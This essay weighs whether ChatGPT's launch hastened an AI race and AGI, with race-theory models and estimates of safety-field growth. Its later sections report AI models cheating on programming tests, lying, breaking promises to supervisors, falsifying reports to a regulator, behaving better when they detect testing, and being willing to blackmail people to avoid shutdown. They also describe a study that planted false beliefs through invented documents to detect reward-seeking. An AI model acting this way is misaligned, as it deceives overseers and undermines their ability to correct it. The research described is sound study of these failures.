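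According to an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". The institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the result "a race to the bottom". The first claim is surely true of Google. Bard ran on a model that Google had owned for well over a year, so ChatGPT changed what the company was willing to release much more than what it could build.

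Microsoft needed less prompting. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with Microsoft the previous summer. Microsoft had early access to GPT-4, a large stake in OpenAI and a distant second place in search, so it had strong reasons to build something like Bing Chat whether or not OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google would then have faced the same competition a little later, from a product with a better model than ChatGPT had at launch.

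Microsoft's challenge to Google in search had little success. Fortune (2023) reported during the American antitrust case against Google that Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by October 2023, but Bing was still a "bit player". Google had reacted to what executives and investors feared, months before anyone could know whether users would leave. Such fear depends on timing and publicity, so the speed and clumsiness of Google's reaction seem to have depended more on the circumstances of that winter than the competition itself did.

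On this evidence, a public race between OpenAI, Microsoft and Google would probably have begun by the middle of 2023. Anthropic had a chatbot and would have joined, though possibly later and more reluctantly. Musk, who launched xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, had quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders years earlier and might have founded a rival in response to GPT-4 instead. But that was one person's decision and much less predictable than Microsoft's interest in search.

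### Does an earlier chatbot mean earlier AGI?

If the same race would have begun a few months later without ChatGPT, that delay matters only if it would also have delayed AGI. One commenter estimated that OpenAI's bet lost three to seven years, but based this on two deliberately false toy models.

The commenter called OpenAI's capabilities work "strictly good" under the compute-constrained model, in which the price of computing power alone determines when advanced AI arrives. On this view, the work produces intermediate systems such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 before then, giving researchers something to study and everyone else a warning.

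In the insight-constrained model, the date depends on a sequence of discoveries. The commenter's examples include the transformer, RLHF, the Chinchilla scaling laws (which describe how to divide computing power between model size and training data) and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Under this model, OpenAI deserves no credit for the warning, because something like ChatGPT was always going to appear at some point in the sequence.

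Neither model fits the launch well. In an insight-constrained world, the launch could speed up AGI only by attracting people and money to the search for later discoveries, because a free chat page was not itself a discovery and developers could already use comparable models. The compute-constrained model assumes that computing prices fall by themselves, but the size of a training run also depends on how much a company will spend, and the 2023 surge in chip sales shows how quickly spending can change. ChatGPT could therefore have brought AGI closer even if only computing power mattered.

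Some of the evidence since 2017 supports each side. Christiano's account of his own research is good evidence that compute limited progress. He expected techniques that build on RLHF, such as having models debate each other, to start working with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The ideas existed years before models were large enough to use them. Hassabis says one reason for merging Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023 was that even Google lacked the computing power for two frontier projects. The steady growth of training compute and of the length of tasks that models can complete also supports this view.

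Two cases support the view that progress depends on insight. Christiano recalls that a 2017 attempt to use RLHF on language models didn't look promising enough to scale up, which changed once transformers were available. The later case is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had early success with them, and around late 2024 Dario Amodei saw this and moved Anthropic's researchers onto the same approach, according to Daily Sabah. The commenter had feared that one lab's discovery would redirect another's work in this way.

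But it also shows that a discovery doesn't stay with the company that made it for long. If several well-funded labs are working at the same frontier and one misses an idea, another will probably find it once the hardware can support it. The evidence up to 2026 therefore favours the view that compute mostly sets the pace of progress, though discoveries set it over shorter periods. On this view, if ChatGPT's launch brought AGI closer, it did so mainly by attracting more money. The insight model applies better to OpenAI's earlier bet on scale, because hardly anyone else was trying it.

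### A formal model of a race

A race can also raise the risk of disaster without changing the date of AGI, by making companies less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a simple model:

- There are *n* teams, each with a capability *c* drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
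- Precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI and wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of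 disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

In the formula, adding teams makes the race more dangerous. The reward for taking less care over safety stays the same, but each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk its own AI would create.

The equilibrium depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. The leader's safety is then its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again up to 1, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *μ* = 2, meaning that the widest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as the whole range of safety.

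| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities all raise the risk in this case, but not in every case. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

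ChatGPT had little effect on the number of teams at the frontier. OpenAI, Google Brain, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were all building large models before the launch. Afterwards xAI joined, but Google merged its two labs, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend teams do. The enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic goes back to the departures from OpenAI in 2020, though it has clearly grown. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman and Amodei refused to join hands on stage.

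Of the factors in the model, information about capabilities changed most. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the model's no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. After November 2022 any company could test its rivals' products on the day they came out and see how far behind it was. In the model, this knowledge makes a disaster more likely.

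Later work makes this conclusion much less secure. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that public knowledge can stop a team from wrongly believing it is behind and cutting corners to catch up. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. The three researchers also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large advantage. By that measure, the contest since 2022 has been less dangerous than the 2013 model assumes, because leads have not lasted. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in about three years, and OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in 2025 after Google launched Gemini 3.

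*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result about information. In its model, two firms advance step by step, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Competition makes them advance dangerously far even when they see each other's progress perfectly, and slower information makes them go further. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the realistic assumption that rivals can observe a firm's internal systems only after a delay, when it deploys them. OpenAI was in that position in November 2022, when it was reacting to a chatbot it had only heard about.

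The models disagree partly because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can respond as they go, which is closer to how AI companies behave. The models don't support precise estimates for 2022, when cutting corners led to wrong answers and rude chatbots rather than disasters. If ChatGPT made the race more dangerous, it probably did so by getting large companies used to releasing products in a hurry. The visibility it brought could have helped them slow down together, but none of the frontier labs agreed to the six-month pause requested in the March 2023 open letter.

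## What did safety researchers gain from it?

If the launch brought AGI a few weeks or months closer, safety researchers lost that much working time, but the field got more people and money sooner than it otherwise would have. Researchers who learn by experimenting on existing models also say, rightly, that they now have far better systems to study, though ChatGPT's launch contributed little to that improvement.

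### The case for working on real models

Christiano defends his RLHF work on the grounds that fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time. He thinks the simplest plausible plan for aligning an AI is to train it on human judgements of its actions, perhaps made with help from other AI systems. He expected the plan to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always tell whether a complicated action will turn out well, and a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to step in. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the problems that might arise if it worked.

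With a working version of RLHF, a researcher who thinks it will teach models to fool their raters can try to produce that failure and show it to a sceptical colleague. Christiano also thought that much of the earlier alignment theory dealt with problems RLHF solves anyway and missed the important ways it fails.

Critics reply that RLHF hides problems, because a model trained this way stops doing things that look bad but may keep doing bad things that look fine. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model under a deliberately weak overseer and check its work with a stronger overseer. He also doubted that leaving the obvious faults in place would have forced companies to find deeper solutions, since they would have used another quick fix. Microsoft released Sydney with obvious faults, which suggests he was right about that.

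Jan Leike was optimistic because of the kind of AI that companies ended up building. In a 2023 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that AGI had once seemed likely to come from agents trained on many games. Such an agent could become very capable without learning language or what people care about. A language model has already learned a great deal about human morality before anyone tries to align it, and fairly little extra training changes its behaviour. InstructGPT had also worked much better than he had hoped, and he reasoned that if failure on the models of the time would be bad news, success must be at least some good news.

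Leike had published much the same argument on 5 December 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. ChatGPT was five days old, so his evidence must have come from earlier models. The argument supports OpenAI's bet on language models, but it would be just as strong if the company had never released ChatGPT.

Leike did not think RLHF would be enough for more capable systems. Raters can only penalise the mistakes they notice, so a model may learn to avoid only the mistakes that people would find. An AI that wants to help would look the same under observation as one that pretends to whenever people are looking, and he wanted experiments that could tell them apart.

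### How much the field grew

The fullest count of people working on AI safety dates from 2025. It lists every safety organisation its author could find and estimates the full-time staff at each, mostly from the organisations' websites. He had made a similar estimate in 2022.

| Measure | 2022 | Latest | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | about 300 | about 600 (2025) | Full-time equivalents at known safety organisations |
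| Policy, governance and advocacy staff | about 100 | about 500 (2025) | The same |
| Researchers in AI governance | 45 | over 300 (2025) | Google Scholar profiles with that label |
| Nvidia's data centre revenue | about $15 billion | about $115 billion (2024) | Fiscal years ending the following January |

The staff numbers are rough. They leave out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and they miss most Chinese groups. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, is listed with 10 people, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. Other errors inflate the count. The list includes Apart Research twice, and it credits a Cambridge centre with 25 governance staff, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

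Governments account for some of the growth. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has 50 technical staff in the count, more than any other organisation, and another 25 working on governance. Including the EU's AI Office and the American institute, the total is about 135 people at public bodies that did not exist in 2022.

Safety funding is harder to measure. *Field Building Analysis*, a page on an unofficial wiki, puts philanthropic funding for 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. The source is weak, and the figure leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Still, it would have to be far too low for safety funding to match spending on capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 computing bill alone was $433 million, more than three times as much.

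The companies keep their safety budgets mostly private. The largest public promise came in July 2023, when OpenAI said it would devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it then had or had ordered to aligning systems smarter than people. Leike, who co-led the project, told 80,000 Hours that this was far more than a threefold increase in OpenAI's investment in alignment. But the promise did not cover computing power OpenAI would buy later, and Leike left the company in 2024.

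Technical safety staff roughly doubled in three years, while sales of the chips that AI companies use rose more than sevenfold in two years. Comparing safety staff with capabilities staff would be fairer, but many people at frontier labs work on both. One outside estimate from around the time of ChatGPT's launch was that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

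### ChatGPT's share of the growth

The 2022 estimate included a projection that the field would have 484 technical staff in 2025 if it kept growing as it had until then. The new count was 620, or 136 more than projected. Those extra 136 account for a little over two fifths of all the growth since 2022.

ChatGPT probably caused much less than two fifths. The second count may have found organisations that the first one missed, and GPT-4, Claude and the public argument over extinction, which all came after the launch, also drew people in. Founding dates don't show a jump. Of the technical groups on the list, 14 started in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Governance and advocacy grew much faster than technical research, and their growth sped up around 2023, so the launch may have had more effect there.

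There is some direct testimony that ChatGPT changed machine learning researchers' minds. Leike said in mid-2023 that these researchers had become much more interested in alignment over the previous six months, and that ChatGPT's success had made it clear there was something real to study. A contributor to the forum discussion *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* had stopped worrying that people in AI safety were "cranks" after eminent scientists came out in support. This respectability makes it easier to choose safety as a career, though it came at least as much from those scientists as from ChatGPT.

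GPT-4 would have attracted many of the same people fifteen weeks later. If ChatGPT made all recruitment happen fifteen weeks earlier, the field had about 7% more technical staff at any given date than it otherwise would have, or roughly 40 more people in 2025.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how much the launch also sped up the arrival of AGI. If AGI comes nine weeks sooner, each of the 300 people already in the field loses nine weeks of work. Each of the 320 who joined by 2025 loses the same nine weeks but started fifteen weeks earlier, for a net gain of six. In total, the field loses 2,700 researcher-weeks and gains 1,920. If AGI comes only three weeks sooner, the field loses 900 and gains 3,840. Later recruits would add to the gain in both cases. This calculation treats every week of every person's work as equally useful, which is surely wrong, and the answer could change depending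 on whether late work is worth more than early work.

### Models that researchers already had

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* agreed with Critch that ChatGPT had been good for public awareness of AI risk and had helped alignment research somewhat, but could not see that researchers were doing things very differently because of it. Safety researchers already knew about text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003, which were open to anyone with a developer account, and were doing good work on them before ChatGPT came out. In the commenter's view, the launch added excitement and investment, mostly aimed at capabilities, which left less time for safety research.

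This is largely correct as a claim about objects of study. Researchers could do more with text-davinci-003 than with ChatGPT because they could use a program to send it thousands of prompts instead of typing each one into a chat page. The main exception is large-scale misuse. Millions of people trying to trick chatbots found weaknesses that a few hundred researchers might have taken years to find. Leike's interviewer gave the example of a model that refuses to help with a crime unless the user says the request is for a play. Leike regarded such failures as a scientific puzzle about what models learn from their training.

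The other reply is that safety researchers already had enough models but needed more colleagues. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that very few people are working on the problem, though an outsider who sees everyone online worrying about AI would assume that plenty are. That is hard to dispute, since there were only about 300 technical safety researchers in the world in 2022. A common estimate at the time was that capabilities research received around a thousand times as much money as safety research.

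By 2026 the shortage had shifted from newcomers to experienced researchers who could work independently and supervise them. An April review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish safety research fellowships that year, about twice the number counted in the whole field in 2025. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Grantmakers were also scarce, with only a few dozen people in the world deciding on grants, and more publicity would do little to fix either shortage.

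This makes the early recruits look more valuable, because a field can only hire people with three years' experience if some people started three years ago. Someone who switched to safety in the spring of 2023 now has roughly the experience these organisations can't find. The launch contributed only the part of that experience that came from bringing those people in months sooner.

### What capable models have shown

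The experiment Leike wanted now exists, at least in an early form. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded in 2023, ran it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looks for a difference between a model that does what its developers want and one that does what it thinks will score well. An automatic grader gives the scores during reinforcement learning, and as long as it rewards what the developers intended, both kinds of model behave identically.

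The team distinguished models that follow their developers from reward-seekers by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts from a world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. A model that follows its developers should side with leadership in both cases, and a reward-seeker should side with the grader. The documents described each party's preferences but not how AI models responded to them, so that the models could not simply copy the behaviour. The team didn't put the same information in a prompt, which would have been easier, because capable models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test.

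Early trials showed that the documents needed two opposed parties. When the team taught a model only one party's preferences, the model tended to infer that everyone else shared them, so its behaviour no longer showed whom it was trying to please.

The experiment used four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Most of the tests involved trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints.

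One test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then either keep its word or break it to finish the job. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

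Early in training, believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise (the probability of breaking it divided by the probability of keeping it). Late in training, the same belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The result has limits. The trend was weaker and mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI sold. To check the method, the team also trained three models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The results for models that outsiders had trained to cheat on tests are more reassuring. On one style feature, that training raised the average shift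 toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

Models don't always mention a grader when they are reasoning about one, so some researchers examine their internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In around 5% of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the prompt said nothing about grading and the model never mentioned it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its training scores. This is better evidence that the model had been using that representation than a correlation would be.

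Other results are more encouraging. Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning had made him nervous. One often cheated on programming tests, another lied a lot, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Between May and November 2025, each new generation of Claude did better. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents to essentially zero.

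The o3 study is a reason to be careful with those scores. A reward-seeking model that suspects it is being graded for good behaviour will behave well, and an audit could record that as alignment. Leike's team found a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and after they removed the data, the model was less aware and better behaved. He concluded that this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, but he was judging his own company's models, and he called the audit a very imperfect measure.

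Capable models also help with the research. According to Leike, by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

None of this work depended on OpenAI launching ChatGPT in November 2022. It required models far more capable than GPT-3.5, because a model has to know something about how companies train AI before it can reason about its grader. The o3 study also needed saved copies from inside OpenAI, which neither ChatGPT nor a developer account would have provided. If OpenAI had waited, its researchers could have done the same experiments on the same kinds of models, perhaps a few weeks later. Anyone who credits the launch with these findings because it sped up AI also has to count that speed-up against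 the launch.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the hardest part of the problem. Leike thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", since people can read and understand what current models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger judged most current models to be pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he agrees in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the crucial test will be overseeing systems smarter than people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Observers also disagree about whether the new research addresses the right problems at all.

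### Researchers who would have waited

Researchers can value experiments on real models without approving of the launch. In 2023, the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, whether the launch had raised or lowered the risk of extinction. He called it a really hard question that perhaps nobody could answer yet, then said it probably would have been better to release ChatGPT a little later. He was happy about how much the launch had advanced the conversation about AI risk, but he thought the public would have discovered how good language models were anyway. A few months earlier, he had publicly asked whether it was wise to rush such an immature technology into every part of the economy.

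Christiano went further in one respect, saying it was reasonable to think that releasing ChatGPT had been "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", even as he argued that Habryka had exaggerated the effect on investment. He did not say that this was his own view, and his own estimate of one to four weeks is small. He was much more comfortable defending the research behind the product. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He took more seriously the objection to his record that people worried about safety had helped train large language models in the first place.

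Other people in the field thought the benefit and the drawback partly cancelled out. One contributor to *How did you update on AI safety in 2023* thought disaster had become less likely that year because many more people were prepared to take the risk seriously, but lowered their estimate only moderately because AGI also looked closer. Another, about to join the UK's institute, thought most of the value of government work lay in building a mature field of AI policy and testing before anyone needed it.

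## How much is extra time to prepare worth?

The comparison of working weeks lost and gained treated every week as equally useful, which few people who study AI risk believe. Some think the most important research takes decades no matter how many people work on it, so extra researchers can't make up for a lost month. Others expect most of the useful work to happen late, on systems that are close to dangerous. Two people can therefore agree that ChatGPT brought AGI nine weeks closer but disagree about whether that did any harm.

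### Research that can't be hurried

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), written a few months before ChatGPT, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that lost time is irreplaceable. The title refers to developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Soares was answering researchers who said their work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because it left less time to prepare while speeding up a kind of alignment research that wasn't the bottleneck.

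Soares separates parallel research, which goes faster when more people join, from serial research, whose steps must follow one another. Serial research needs *serial time*, calendar time that extra staff can't replace. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. 900 of them come in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 make up four projects that take 25 years each, whatever the staffing. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. An event that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little time for the serial projects, even if it also got all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

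Soares's clearest example of parallel work is many people studying how an AI thinks. His example of serial work is finding the right concepts for reasoning about minds and goals. He thought that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to abandon it, finds a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes. He called even his figure of 25 years optimistic.

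He had expected humanity to fail even if top researchers flocked to alignment once AGI was near, because they would have to fit a great many researcher-years of work into very few calendar years.

The evidence for such long serial chains is thin. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord included "serial depth" among the reasons to start early. But it was the factor he was least sure of, and the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. Soares cited general relativity, which took Einstein about eight years from first idea to final equations. Soares could reply that Einstein used geometry that mathematicians had spent decades developing, and that nobody has done the equivalent for alignment.

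Commenters on Soares's post pointed out that engineering is far easier to do in parallel than mathematics, as wartime technology shows. The response was that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody invents a framework for solving it, thousands of engineers can build on it.

Results since then give some support to the engineers. The simple training fixes that improved Claude's audit scores didn't require a new theory of minds. Soares doubts that the same approach will work on systems smarter than their overseers, and tests on current models can't settle the question.

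Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". Quadrupling a team of skilled people doesn't finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an old one. One reply was that more researchers still help, because if a few lines of research turn out vastly better than the rest, trying twice as many roughly doubles the expected value of the best one. But each line may need a minimum number of years to produce results, which extra people can't shorten.

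### The price of a lost month

If only serial time counts, any event that brings AGI closer is a loss, and no number of recruits can make up for it. The size of the loss depends on whether researchers needed the lost weeks. In Soares's model, with AGI 26 years away, losing two months changes nothing.

Nobody knows how long the serial work will take. As an illustration, if every length from 0 to 50 years were equally likely, each year lost would lower the chance of finishing in time by two percentage points. Losing two months would lower it by a third of a point, while losing the three to seven years that one commenter attributed to OpenAI's whole bet on language models would lower it by 6 to 14 points. A third of a point is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, but a fairly small benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

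One reply to Soares gave a much lower estimate. Its author valued each doubling of the time between understanding the basic form AGI will take and reaching strong superintelligence at 0.5% to 1% of the future. Cutting that period from six years to five years and ten months loses about 4% of a doubling, worth at most 0.04% of the future. Another participant expected the period's length to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

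Extreme pessimism makes the launch matter less. Someone who is sure that the serial work takes 25 years and that AGI will arrive in six expects disaster with or without ChatGPT. That person may value two more months of life, or two more months in which governments might stop the companies, but the research still won't be finished in time.

A commenter asked Soares whether capabilities research also has serial steps that can't be hurried. If it does, the money and staff that ChatGPT attracted would have brought AGI only slightly closer. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks few such steps remain. The evidence that the speed of progress depends mostly on computing power fits that guess, because companies can buy computing power.

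### When the preparation clock started

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* estimated the loss of preparation time at three to seven years and asked whether any benefit could outweigh that much extra time for alignment work. Another replied that the extra years would have been worth very little, because researchers who did not yet understand language models would have spent the time on dead ends.

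The second commenter's reason was that language models had undermined several old assumptions. Earlier writing often assumed that a capable AI must be an agent pursuing its own goals, with a mind more like a computer program than a human mind. It also relied on thought experiments like the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, often in a way the user would hate. A machine guided by something like a language model would probably understand what the user meant. On this view, solving alignment may require people who have learned from language models, so OpenAI took away few years that researchers could have used well.

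The first commenter restated this as a claim about *preparation time*, which runs from the first chance to make real technical progress on the problem until AGI arrives. In this account, OpenAI's bet brought AGI closer but also made preparation time start earlier. Without the bet, it might have started just before AGI, or never. The second commenter agreed that this summary was exactly correct.

If the bet brought language models forward by *s* years and AGI by *a* years, it lengthened preparation time by *s* − *a* years. For example, if *s* is five and the price of computing determines when AGI arrives, *a* is zero and researchers gain five years to prepare. If every later discovery also comes five years earlier, *a* is five and they gain nothing. They lose preparation time only if the bet brought AGI forward by more than it brought language models forward.

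The first commenter thought the answer depended on whether language models were already on the path to AGI. The commenter guessed that they were, and that they appear a fairly predictable number of years before AGI because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. In that case, OpenAI would not have changed the time to prepare between the two. The remaining loss would be the years before language models appeared, whose value depends on how much researchers could have learned without them.

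Safety researchers could have learned something from more time before ChatGPT, since some of the work done before it proved useful later. Christiano and his colleagues developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, and it transferred to language models once those were good enough. The worry that a system might behave well only while people can correct it also predates ChatGPT, and researchers now design experiments around it. Most of the other early work may still have led to dead ends.

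*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) supports the other side. It surveys progress in alignment research and finds that much of it came in the last four or five years, as the field grew and turned to language models. That is one researcher's assessment, and a field that doubles in size should make faster progress whatever it studies. The period also began before ChatGPT's release.

The timing weakens the argument as a defence of the launch. Researchers could already use GPT-3 and its successors, so the period for technical research began before ChatGPT. For the launch alone, *s* is close to zero and *a* is a few weeks, so the net effect is a small loss of preparation time. ChatGPT did start the period of public attention. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's approach as a way to stretch the time between the world taking AI seriously and humans losing control, and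 finds it "less crazy" than before.

Researchers might also have to start preparing again if the first AGI is not a language model, because some of today's research could then look as misdirected as the older work does now. Some methods would probably carry over, including ways to translate a system's internal activity into English, compare two versions of a system, or train it to admit what it has done. Researchers would also keep what they have learned about which questions are worth asking.

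### Early work and late work

Ord weighed these considerations eight years before ChatGPT. His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and which work will help. A researcher might spend ten years on a part of the problem that turns out not to matter, or that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

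Ord thought other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing direction is easier before people have committed to the wrong one. Training is useful for longer if it comes sooner. A movement's growth can compound, and he thought one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might change its values or cause it to collapse. He also wanted some direct research early on, because it helps people choose a direction, gives the subject academic credibility and attracts recruits.

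ChatGPT's launch looks fairly good by these standards. It drew attention and people into the field, and some of the preparation time lost came from years when safety research was less well informed. But Ord was writing when the median estimate in a survey of 174 experts was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left 25 years or more for growth to compound. With AGI a few years away, recruits have less time to become useful, and much more of the direct work has to start immediately.

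Christiano puts even more weight on late work. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when people have systems much closer to posing a risk, because only those systems will show realistic forms of deception or cheating to earn a reward. He also argued that little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018, so having a ChatGPT-style wake-up a week earlier did little harm and might have helped.

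The experiments on reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 support his view, at least for problems of that kind, and show that empirical research has serial limits of its own. People ready to study reward-seeking in 2022 had to wait for a model that did it, no matter how many of them there were.

If Christiano is right that the valuable period is the last two years before AGI, bringing the whole sequence of models forward by nine weeks makes that period start and end nine weeks sooner without shortening it. The time lost comes from the less productive years before it. The loss would be more serious if the launch also sped up development during those last two years, for example by permanently raising how much companies spend on it.

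### An illustration with numbers

The following example compares recruits gained with time lost. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The safety field has *n* researchers when ChatGPT comes out and then grows continuously at a rate *r* of 0.3 a year, or about 35% with compounding. That is between the growth of technical safety staff from 2022 to 2025 (about 26% a year) and the growth of all safety staff, including policy and advocacy (about 40%). AGI arrives *T* = 6 years after the release. The total work done by then is

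*n*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*, or about 16.8*n* researcher-years.

Without the release, AGI arrives *d* years later, but the field stays at *n* people for *g* years before it starts to grow. The total is then

*n*[*g* + (e^(*r*(*T* + *d* − *g*)) − 1)/*r*].

If the release brings AGI forward by two months and the field's growth by six, the total without it is 15.4*n*, so the release adds 1.4*n*. If it brings both forward by six months, the total without it is 17.3*n*, so the release subtracts 0.5*n*. The table also shows results for cases where only some of the work counts.

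| Which work counts | AGI 2 months sooner, growth 6 months sooner | Both 6 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, equally | Gain of 1.4*n* researcher-years | Loss of 0.5*n* researcher-years |
| Only work in the last two years before AGI | Gain of about 10% | No change |
| Only serial time | Loss of 2 months | Loss of 6 months |

When all work counts equally, the release increases the total as long as *d* is less than about five-sixths of *g*. Each month lost at the end is a month of work by a field six times its original size. Each month by which growth starts sooner adds a month at that full size but removes one at the original size, for a net gain equal to five months of work at the original size. If growth comes forward by six months, the break-even point for *d* is therefore five months.

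Shorter timelines make the trade worse because the field has less time to grow. With only two years until AGI, the release would have to shorten preparation time by less than about two and a half months to break even. With twelve years, the limit would be almost the full six months.

People's assumptions about *T* have changed a great deal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" could mean 10 or 20 years, and that this was already a reason to start preparing. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A fair verdict on the launch should then average over short and long timelines, and the launch will look better to people who give the long ones more weight.

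If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by nine weeks and recruitment forward by fifteen, which are the more plausible figures, the net gain is about 0.4*n*. With 300 researchers in 2022, that is roughly 120 researcher-years out of 5,000. The earlier comparison gave a loss because it counted only the people who had joined by 2025. On the same figures, the gain exceeds the loss once more than 450 people have joined, which would happen in about 2026 if technical staff kept growing as they had since 2022.

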